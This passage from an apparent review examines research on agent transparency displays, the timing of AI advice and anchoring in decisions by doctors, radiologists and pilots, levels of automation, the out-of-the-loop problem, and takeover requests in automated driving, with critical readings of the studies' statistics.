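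The evidence for this trend is uneven. Twelve of the experiments used students or other people who did not do the job for a living, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some papers reported so few statistics that the reviewers could not pool the results, so they compared the directions of the effects instead. Five experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together, and in three of these, performance improved while the other two measures were no worse. Results also depended on how researchers measured awareness. In one experiment, transparency improved scores on the SAGAT test but not SART self-ratings.

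In a later experiment from the same group, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship's navigators to interpret what a system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the designers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, then developed the display in workshops with five.

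More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because people who can see a system's reasoning should be better at answering questions about it. The more informative result is that although complex traffic generally made awareness worse, transparency cancelled out this effect for comprehension (level 2). The display therefore helped most when traffic was confusing, as a supervisor would want.

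The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. This may partly explain why their workload did not rise, since people who can take more time over a display don't have to work harder at it. A navigator with 15 minutes before two ships meet has time for the delay, but one with 30 seconds may not. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful with transparency where time is critical.

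### No dependable average benefit

Rajabiyazdi was dissatisfied with reviews that describe results without calculating how large and consistent they are, so *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports meta-analyses. One pooled ten studies of task performance and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

This result contradicts the 2022 review less than it seems to. A review that compares the directions of effects can find a trend even if the effects are small or imprecise, while a meta-analysis has to estimate their average size and allow for how much they vary. Failing to find a benefit also doesn't show that there is none. If transparency helps in some jobs and hurts in others, an average across ten studies will be close to zero or very uncertain, and of little use to the designer of a particular display. But the result does rule out treating transparency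 as a safe default that improves any system.

Reviews of the early military experiments disagree in a similar way. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), summarising research on their own model in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reported that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five experiments for Australia's defence research agency, several co-written by Chen. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments adding further information made it worse. In the only experiment that measured situation awareness, showing the agent's reasoning and predictions improved it, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

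*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that suggest why extra information can make supervision worse. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles with the help of an agent that sometimes suggested a different route. In the first experiment, they had information only about their current route, and access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, meaning less inclined to accept its wrong suggestions. When the researchers added further, ambiguous information, complacency returned and performance fell. People who can't tell what information implies may decide that the agent is better placed to judge.

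In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasoning made little difference to their complacency, probably because they could now compare the routes themselves and learned little new from it. Differences between individuals seemed to matter more.

### Army pilots with and without a transparency panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency together with how a system takes over tasks. Their participants were 24 qualified US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, each pilot had to respond to warning lights, retune a radio on spoken instructions, keep a moving circle on a target, and manage fuel in two tanks, all at the same time.

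An automated system could take over any of these tasks. It used a computer model to estimate the pilot's workload from the simulation's current demands, not from the pilot's bodily signals. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system selected the task whose automation would reduce the workload most, and when the estimate fell below a lower threshold, it selected a task to give back. The researchers set the automation to score about 80% on each task (85% on tracking), roughly as well as a novice or slightly better, so handing over every task was not always wise.

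Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions, one for every combination of two displays and two kinds of handover. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds. The opaque display showed only the switches that turned automation on and off. In voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In forced handover, the system made the change itself, and the pilot could not prevent or reverse it. SAGAT questions tested the pilots' awareness during each session.

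Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency raised workload, lowered comprehension and projection, and had no reliable effect on trust. They had expected it to reduce workload and improve awareness and trust. They reported that voluntary handover preserved comprehension and improved the calibration of trust, but had no clear overall effect on workload. They judged the transparent display with forced handover the worst combination and the opaque display with voluntary handover the best. They recommend the latter as the default for Army aircraft, with transparency only on request or in calmer phases such as training.

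The paper's averages support only part of this. The table below gives the most important ones. The paper reports its performance and gaze figures with minus signs so that higher numbers mean more workload or more trust. The table omits those signs, so higher performance scores are better.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
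| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Gaze on fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

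The claim that the transparent display increased workload is the least secure. Pilots rated their workload almost the same with both displays. The reported increase comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, and only two of these, multitasking efficiency and the warning lights score, differed reliably between the displays when tested individually. According to the text, the transparent display made both worse, but in the table both are better. A mix-up over the minus signs would explain this, in which case the display may have helped pilots handle several tasks at once.

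The projection scores are also puzzling, because they are much higher with the transparent display, but the paper concludes that the opaque display was better. For questions with a numerical answer, the researchers scored how far the pilot was from the true value, so a high score might mean a large error. But the paper also states that higher scores always mean better awareness, so the direction of the effect is unclear. The only projection question quoted in the paper was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which a pilot could answer well without knowing what the automation was about to do.

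The evidence on comprehension is clearer. When handover was forced, pilots scored lower with the transparent display than with the opaque one (0.57 against 0.70). When it was voluntary, the gap was only 0.03. Voluntary handover raised comprehension scores by 0.15 with the opaque display and 0.25 with the transparent one. This benefit is narrower than the word "comprehension" suggests, because one of the questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and pilots who had flipped the switches themselves only had to remember what they had done. It is still useful, because a pilot who has lost track of which tasks are automated may leave one unattended. However, pilots perceived less of the current state of the simulation when handover was voluntary (an average score of 0.56 against 0.64), perhaps because they were busy considering suggestions. The paper's design recommendations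 don't mention this drawback.

The finding on trust rests mainly on where pilots looked, since their questionnaire answers did not differ reliably between conditions. Pilots spent less time looking at the automated fuel task after a voluntary handover, which Vogl and colleagues took as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But the automation was equally reliable in all four conditions, so less looking does not by itself show better calibration. Pilots who looked less may have trusted the automation appropriately, or they may have neglected a system that performed only about as well as a novice. They could also have handed over the fuel task when it needed little watching.

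The results support voluntary handover more clearly than they support the opaque display. Pilots scored much higher on the radio task when they had the choice, and the simple average of the four task scores was highest for the transparent display with voluntary handover (75.7), followed by the opaque display with voluntary handover (72.7). Both forced conditions averaged about 67. With only 24 pilots and four short sessions, the gap between the two best conditions could well be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the panel interfered with the work.

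The panel was also an unusual form of transparency because it mostly told pilots what the system had concluded about them. Bhaskara describes an alternative to the SAT model, Lyons's 2013 model, which separates what a robot tells people about itself and its surroundings from what it tells them about their own state. A graph of the pilot's estimated workload is mostly the second kind, whereas the ship display showed how the system interpreted the traffic. The Army panel also let pilots adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions, so the two displays differed in more than the information they showed.

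### Why the same idea helps in one place and not in another

Whether this information helps depends partly on whether the operator has something to decide. When a system proposes a plan, the operator can immediately check its reasoning for a faulty step. This fits Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, in which graphs of the system's calculations improved students' decisions, though they also made students agree with the system more often. Someone who only monitors the system has no such use for the information. The experiments on monitoring also rarely measured performance, so most could not have detected an improvement.

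Where the information appears also matters. The best evidence comes from three experiments with licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator, reported by Skraaning and Jamieson in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). According to van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, the first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components. The displays showed the automation's activity beside the relevant pump or valve, and there were also some dedicated screens and spoken messages. Operators found the task less complex, responded faster when something went wrong and noticed more deviations in the plant.

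In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and two additional displays showed its activities, past steps and alerts. The operators' awareness, workload and success in reaching their goals did not change, but they became worse at detecting deviations and verifying information. The extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. But the agent was also far more capable than in the earlier experiments, so the position of the information may not be the only reason. When an agent runs everything, the operator has to watch both the plant and the agent, however the screens are arranged.

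It is unclear how showing a system's reasoning affects people under time pressure. The navigators took longer when the system showed its reasoning, which should hurt people who have no time to spare. In the Army simulation, however, pilots did no worse on the warning lights with an extra panel open, even though the lights went out after five seconds and the panel gave them one more place to look. Perhaps they ignored the panel when they were busy, or perhaps the graph showed them when they could relax. Neither experiment varied the time available, which would test the effect directly.

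Some information on a screen helps operators more than other information. The convoy experiments suggest that showing an agent's reasoning helps when it fills a gap in what the operator knows, and that ambiguous additions do harm. Chen and colleagues cite a study of automated air traffic control in which colours and symbols that showed uncertainty improved people's judgement, but adding the aircraft's projected paths did not significantly improve accuracy further. It is therefore more useful for a designer to ask which decision the operator might get wrong, and show what would reveal the mistake, than to fill in all three SAT levels as a checklist.

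Vogl and colleagues recommend showing reasons only on request. This would keep the screen clear, but their experiment did not include such a display. The approach also suits a person who receives a proposal, and so knows there is a decision to make, better than one who supervises a system that is already acting. A supervisor may not realise that anything is wrong, and so would have no cause to ask.

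## When advice appears and what the person must do first

The sepsis tool could show its recommendation as soon as the doctor opens the patient's record, or wait until the doctor has entered a diagnosis, asked for help or waited half a minute. It could also present the evidence without a recommendation. The timing matters because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what we learned or decided first.

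### Five sequences

| Sequence | What the doctor has when committing to a decision | Likely anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | The patient's readings and the recommendation | The recommendation |
| Judge first, then see advice | The readings alone for the first decision, both for the final one | The doctor's own first answer |
| Advice on request | The readings, plus the recommendation if the doctor asked for it | The recommendation if the doctor asks early, the doctor's own view if late or never |
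| Advice after a delay | Both, after some time with the readings alone | Either, depending on whether the doctor used the time to think |
| Evidence without a recommendation | The readings and the evidence for and against each diagnosis | The diagnosis the doctor looks at first, or the one with the strongest-looking evidence |

Judging first, advice on request and a delay are all forms of cognitive forcing.

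### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI advice

Medicine already used steps that force clinicians to stop and think, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They recruited 199 people from an online platform and showed them pictures of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

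The paper compares six designs, and each person worked with one or two of them. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three were forcing designs, in which people had to click a button to see the suggestion, choose for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image.

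| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust (1–5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, although on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much better without it. Overall accuracy did not improve, probably because people also rejected more correct advice. By a rough calculation from the averages, when the advice was correct, people chose the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if it appeared at once and 67% with forcing. Correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this small loss almost cancelled the larger gain on meals with wrong advice.

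The paper describes a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this is limited. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system could be due to chance, and people found the task equally difficult with either kind of design. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which a designer should choose: a button, a first judgement or a delay.

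Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and the replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose only from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But the two groups gained about equally on the ingredient alone.

### Radiologists who judged first

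Professionals may hold on to a first answer more firmly than amateurs do. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise.

Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's results later changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. They reported 65% of the findings the AI had flagged, compared with 71% among radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start.

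The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle if it put the likelihood at 60% or more. This threshold allows a closer test of anchoring, because findings just above and just below it should be similar. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below. Radiologists who made their own judgement first reported 40% and 25%. The gap was wider in the first group, so the triangle itself seems to have influenced them.

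Early advice from the AI helped radiologists when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the findings with the clearest correct answers, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its results at once were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who made their own judgement first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the results at once and 90% for those who judged first, but this is a poor measure of performance, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

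Judging first did not take longer; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But radiologists who judged first called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who did not, though with so few people this difference could be chance. Those who judged first also rated the AI lower for speed. They had to reopen a finished diagnosis to consider its advice.

Another difference favours showing advice at once. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's results from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who judged first. The first group seems to have treated the disagreement as a reason for doubt, and raising such doubt is one of the more useful effects of a second opinion.

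### Doctors and a language model

Doctors revised their answers much more readily in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. For each written case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI, which gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs.

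Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%, while those who worked on the case alone before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Consulting the AI second raised scores on these parts in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

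The answer format may explain why these doctors revised more than the radiologists. A doctor can add a missing diagnosis to a list without admitting that the rest was wrong, whereas a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" must reverse a judgement.

The trial also found that the model anchored on the doctors' answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. Yet when it was given them at the start, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is a poor second opinion, and its agreement may make the doctor more confident in a mistake. The model, GPT-4, is now old, but designers can avoid the problem with any model by running it on the case before giving it the doctor's answers.

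### Using disagreement without asking anyone to back down

If people seldom abandon a first answer, someone else could settle their disagreements with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by combining decisions from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos.

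The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. People who received advice that contradicted their own view adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was right (an RAIR of 0.34) and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong (an RSR of 0.80). The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

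The two pairs of figures add up to 1.14 and 1.18, so the tie-breakers were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. They gained mostly by siding with the AI more often, in datasets where it was right 77% of the time. The advantage could disappear with a weaker AI. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse than explained advice in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, which people can barely detect unaided. An organisation that already has two people read each scan could adopt it more cheaply than one with a single doctor on duty.

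### Questions before acceptance

Answering first does not always protect people from wrong advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six interface designs for diabetes meal planning, with 18 people per design. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time with the help of one design.

People gave up a right answer after wrong AI advice in 94 of 203 cases and corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 200 of 481. These figures give an RSR of 0.54 and an RAIR of 0.42, which add up to slightly less than 1. People changed their answers about as readily for wrong advice as for right advice, even though they had committed to an answer first.

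The third step worked better when it gave people information than when it gave them a task. Accuracy rose for people who saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own. It did not reliably rise for people who had to rate their own and the AI's confidence, or for people who had to consider questions written by the AI. People also rated the questions as less easy and less useful than a plain written explanation. The paper is inconsistent about other results, including whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy and whether the questions or a chart of past performance lowered trust, so those comparisons are of little use.

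Asking people questions about an AI's plan had similarly uncertain effects in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 214 people reviewed a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and others did both or neither.

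People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but they did significantly better only than people who answered the "what if" questions, not than those who answered no questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that forcing reduced over-reliance. The paper's statistical models, which adjusted for differences between people, gave conflicting results on accuracy. Overall workload was about the same in all four groups, and people found the "what if" questions more helpful even though the questions didn't help.

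### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that forcing does not solve the main problem: the AI's explanation supports only its own choice. Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it. An AI that delays its recommendation still acts like Bluster, so a doctor who disagrees gets little help with any other diagnosis.

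Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, works more like Prudence. In an example about skin lesions, the tool first narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric and itchy and has recently changed colour). The doctor repeats this for the other diagnoses and then decides.

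Miller says good diagnosticians already work much like this, citing a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. The best performers formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

One way to produce such evidence is to calculate a weight for each feature of the case:

weight = log [P(feature if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(feature if it is false)]

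If high lactate is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in other patients, its weight for sepsis is log 4, which is positive and so supports the diagnosis. A negative weight counts against it. A model can add the weights if the features are roughly independent. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that uses this method on images of skin lesions.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 non-experts to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The model was wrong for half of the houses.

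| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. Showing evidence on all three prices improved the score slightly without taking people longer. Hiding the prediction while showing evidence only for that prediction combined the drawbacks of both approaches, since people couldn't tell what the evidence meant and often ignored it.

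When a model is wrong half the time, any design that discourages agreement with it has an advantage. If people had agreed at the same rates but the model had been right more than about 76% of the time, showing its prediction would have produced more right answers than discouraging agreement, even assuming that everyone who avoided the model's mistakes answered correctly. Evidence could also mislead people. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and in a follow-up study everyone who saw it chose medium.

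In a second test, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence were no more accurate than people who saw only a recommendation, and they took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9. The earlier test may have found no difference in time because its recommendation group also had evidence to read.

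Benk and Miller argue that recommendations did hidden harm by lowering how much evidence people required before reporting a theme. Here the leaning c describes readiness to report a theme, not readiness to accept advice. It was 0.19 lower with recommendations than with no AI. With evidence alone, it was 0.09 lower than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. A lower threshold would be dangerous in the paper's own example, where a match means accusing a suspect. But people without AI were reluctant to report a theme, so the same shift could be an improvement in a job where misses are the greater danger.

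In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim and only three opened neither. This result runs counter to Miller's worry that people might ignore evidence as they often ignore explanations. However, participants also had the AI's verdict, and when it was wrong they still followed it about 36% of the time.

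### Choosing a sequence for the job

Forcing people to think takes the same amount of time whether or not the advice is wrong, so its value depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a 30-second delay reduces the acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points, the average reduction in the meal experiment. Over 100 decisions, the delays add up to 50 minutes. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, they prevent four wrong acceptances, or one for about every 12 minutes of delay. If only 2% is wrong, preventing one wrong acceptance takes more than two and a half hours of delay, without counting the effect of any correct advice that people reject.

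When staff make hundreds of routine decisions a day, it is therefore usually sensible to show advice at once, provided that the AI is more accurate than they are and mistakes are easy to reverse. The organisation can check a sample of decisions afterwards for mistakes. If staff had to enter an answer on every case before seeing the advice, they would probably soon get into the habit of entering anything to reveal it, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

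Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's advice makes more sense when their independent view is valuable, as with an experienced radiologist or a trainee who needs the practice. It also leaves a record of what the AI changed. Staff may not welcome that record because, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) notes, this order shows them that someone is reliably tracking when they adopt a recommendation. The organisation should decide in advance what happens when the person and the AI disagree. Without a colleague to consult or a test to order, people will probably keep their first answer.

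Giving advice only on request suits experts who know when they are unsure, but it cannot help a doctor who is confidently wrong and sees no reason to ask. Delaying the advice is useful only if the person has something to examine in the meantime, and it is unsuitable in an emergency.

Showing evidence without a recommendation best suits rare, serious decisions with several plausible answers and time to compare them. Miller proposes it for such cases and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Both controlled tests used members of the public on short tasks, so the case for using this approach with specialists is still mainly theoretical.

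One tool could also use different sequences for different cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons, or get a second opinion, only when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This would spare them the extra work on most images. But it would miss cases in which the radiologist agrees with the AI and both are wrong. The extra step may also be least necessary for critical findings. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 11 percentage points more of the flagged non-critical findings than those who judged first. For critical findings, the difference was only two points, perhaps because radiologists already examined those more carefully.

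## Passing control between person and machine

So far the doctor has made the final decision. When a tool can also act on its own advice, designers have to decide how much it may do alone and how a person takes over when it cannot continue.

### One task from manual to fully automatic

Suppose a patient with sepsis needs a drug, delivered by a pump, to keep their blood pressure up. A hospital could automate this task to any of the following levels.

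| Level | The system | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Does nothing | Reads the pressure, chooses a dose and sets the pump |
| Gathers information | Highlights a fall in pressure | Works out what it means, chooses and sets the dose |
| Analyses information | Forecasts dangerously low pressure in ten minutes | Chooses and sets the dose |
| Recommends | Proposes a dose | Accepts or changes it and sets the pump |
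| Acts with consent | Sets the pump once the doctor approves | Approves or refuses |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces a new dose and sets it after 30 seconds | Can stop it |
| Acts and reports | Sets the pump and displays the change | Can reverse it |
| Fully automatic | Sets the pump without reporting | Has no routine part |

Published scales divide levels of automation differently. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes a ten-level scale by Kaber and Endsley, who found that people performed best at low to intermediate levels. In one of the best arrangements, person and machine shared the monitoring, planning and choice of options, and the person made the final decision.

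The levels mix different kinds of automation. The second and third automate the handling of information, while the later ones automate the choice of a dose and then the action. Researchers often divide a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a system can automate each to a different extent. For example, a system can make a diagnosis fully automatically and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

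### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and do the remaining tasks. Because the system usually runs smoothly, these people get little practice at the work they may suddenly have to take over.

People who hand a task over to a machine first lose track of what is happening, then gradually lose the skill to do the task themselves. After six hours of automatic dosing, a doctor called to the bedside may not know that the pump has already raised the dose four times, a sign that the drug is no longer working. Over months or years, the doctor's skill also fades as they set fewer doses by hand. The pump is most likely to alert the doctor when its rules have stopped working, so the doctor has to take over the hardest cases with the least preparation.

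*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which operators removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared several levels of automation and found that intermediate levels best preserved awareness and the ability to resume the task. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases in which operators may have been unable to work out what was happening and retake control. Accidents have many causes, however, and investigators cannot repeat them with less automation to isolate its effect.

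### Better routine work, worse recovery

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the resulting trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) Their evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the result always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

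| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work and somewhat lower workload, but with poorer situation awareness and recovery. The workload results were especially uneven, since workload rose strongly with automation in two experiments. The rankings record only whether differences were statistically significant, so they don't show how much performance a designer would gain or lose.

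The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments that compared automated information with automated choice of action, where the correlation with recovery was −0.90. This suggests that people recover better if they still choose what to do, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the system highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the system itself changed an aircraft's altitude. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts.

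Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they resolved about as many. The students who decided for themselves raised more false alarms, which is a drawback of keeping people involved. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness, so it is unclear whether the slower group had lost track of the traffic or was waiting for the system to act.

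### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Most experiments in the meta-analysis used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed nuclear operators in a full control-room simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their awareness rose as automation increased, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

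Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. In the experiment, a valve failed to close while the automated procedures kept working, so the automation should have helped crews manage the fault. The awareness test required crews to identify which plant readings were important rather than report their current values, so operators could have answered partly from general knowledge. The study also did not measure routine performance, and it may have had too few crews to detect a real difference.

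They added that the operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. This is a weaker point, because people judge their own awareness poorly. The objection about the valve is the strongest, but the experiment is still relevant because many emergencies begin with a fault in the plant rather than in the automation, and for those the result is reassuring.

Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers cannot infer how a control room will behave from small laboratory tasks. An experiment in which experts lose their automation midway through a realistic job and must report current readings would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the existing data.

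### A handover step by step

In automated driving, a takeover request is a signal that the driver must resume control. For example, a car driving itself along a motorway at 108 km/h might issue one when it detects roadworks where it cannot follow the lane markings.

1. The trigger is the car's conclusion that it will soon be unable to continue. A late trigger uses up time that no later step can recover.
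2. The driver has to notice the request and understand that it requires action. A sound may reach someone looking at a phone sooner than a symbol on the dashboard.
3. The driver rebuilds awareness by finding the roadworks, checking the mirrors and predicting what nearby cars will do.
4. The driver takes over by steering or braking. Hands can reach the wheel before the driver understands the traffic, so a quick grip is no proof of a safe takeover.
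5. The car confirms who is in control. Without a clear signal, each side could leave the steering to the other, or both could try to steer.

If the roadworks are 300 metres away, the driver has ten seconds. A driver who needs two seconds to notice the request, five to understand the traffic and two to change lane has one second to spare. At 200 metres, the same driver has less than seven seconds and would have to act before understanding the traffic. These times are hypothetical, but they show why an average takeover time is a poor basis for design, since half of all drivers may need longer. The car therefore needs a fallback, such as slowing down and stopping safely.

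Drivers can misjudge whether they are ready to take back control, so asking them is not enough. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and were slower to recognise hazards than people who were driving themselves. How much attention drivers withdraw is less certain. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

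### Consent, veto and forced switching

Before a system takes over a task or gives one back, it can ask for the person's consent or allow a veto. It can also make the change regardless. Consent and veto can lead to the same result if the person is paying attention. If the person does not respond, a system that needs consent will do nothing, while one that allows a veto will go ahead.

Which default is better depends on what each mistake would cost. If nobody responds, acting is the better choice when

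p × M > (1 − p) × W

where p is the chance that the proposed action is right, M is the harm from failing to take a right action and W is the harm from taking a wrong one. If the pump's proposals are right 95% of the time, a veto is the better default unless a wrong dose does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. Forced switching makes sense only when there is no time even for a veto, or when the person may be unable to respond at all.

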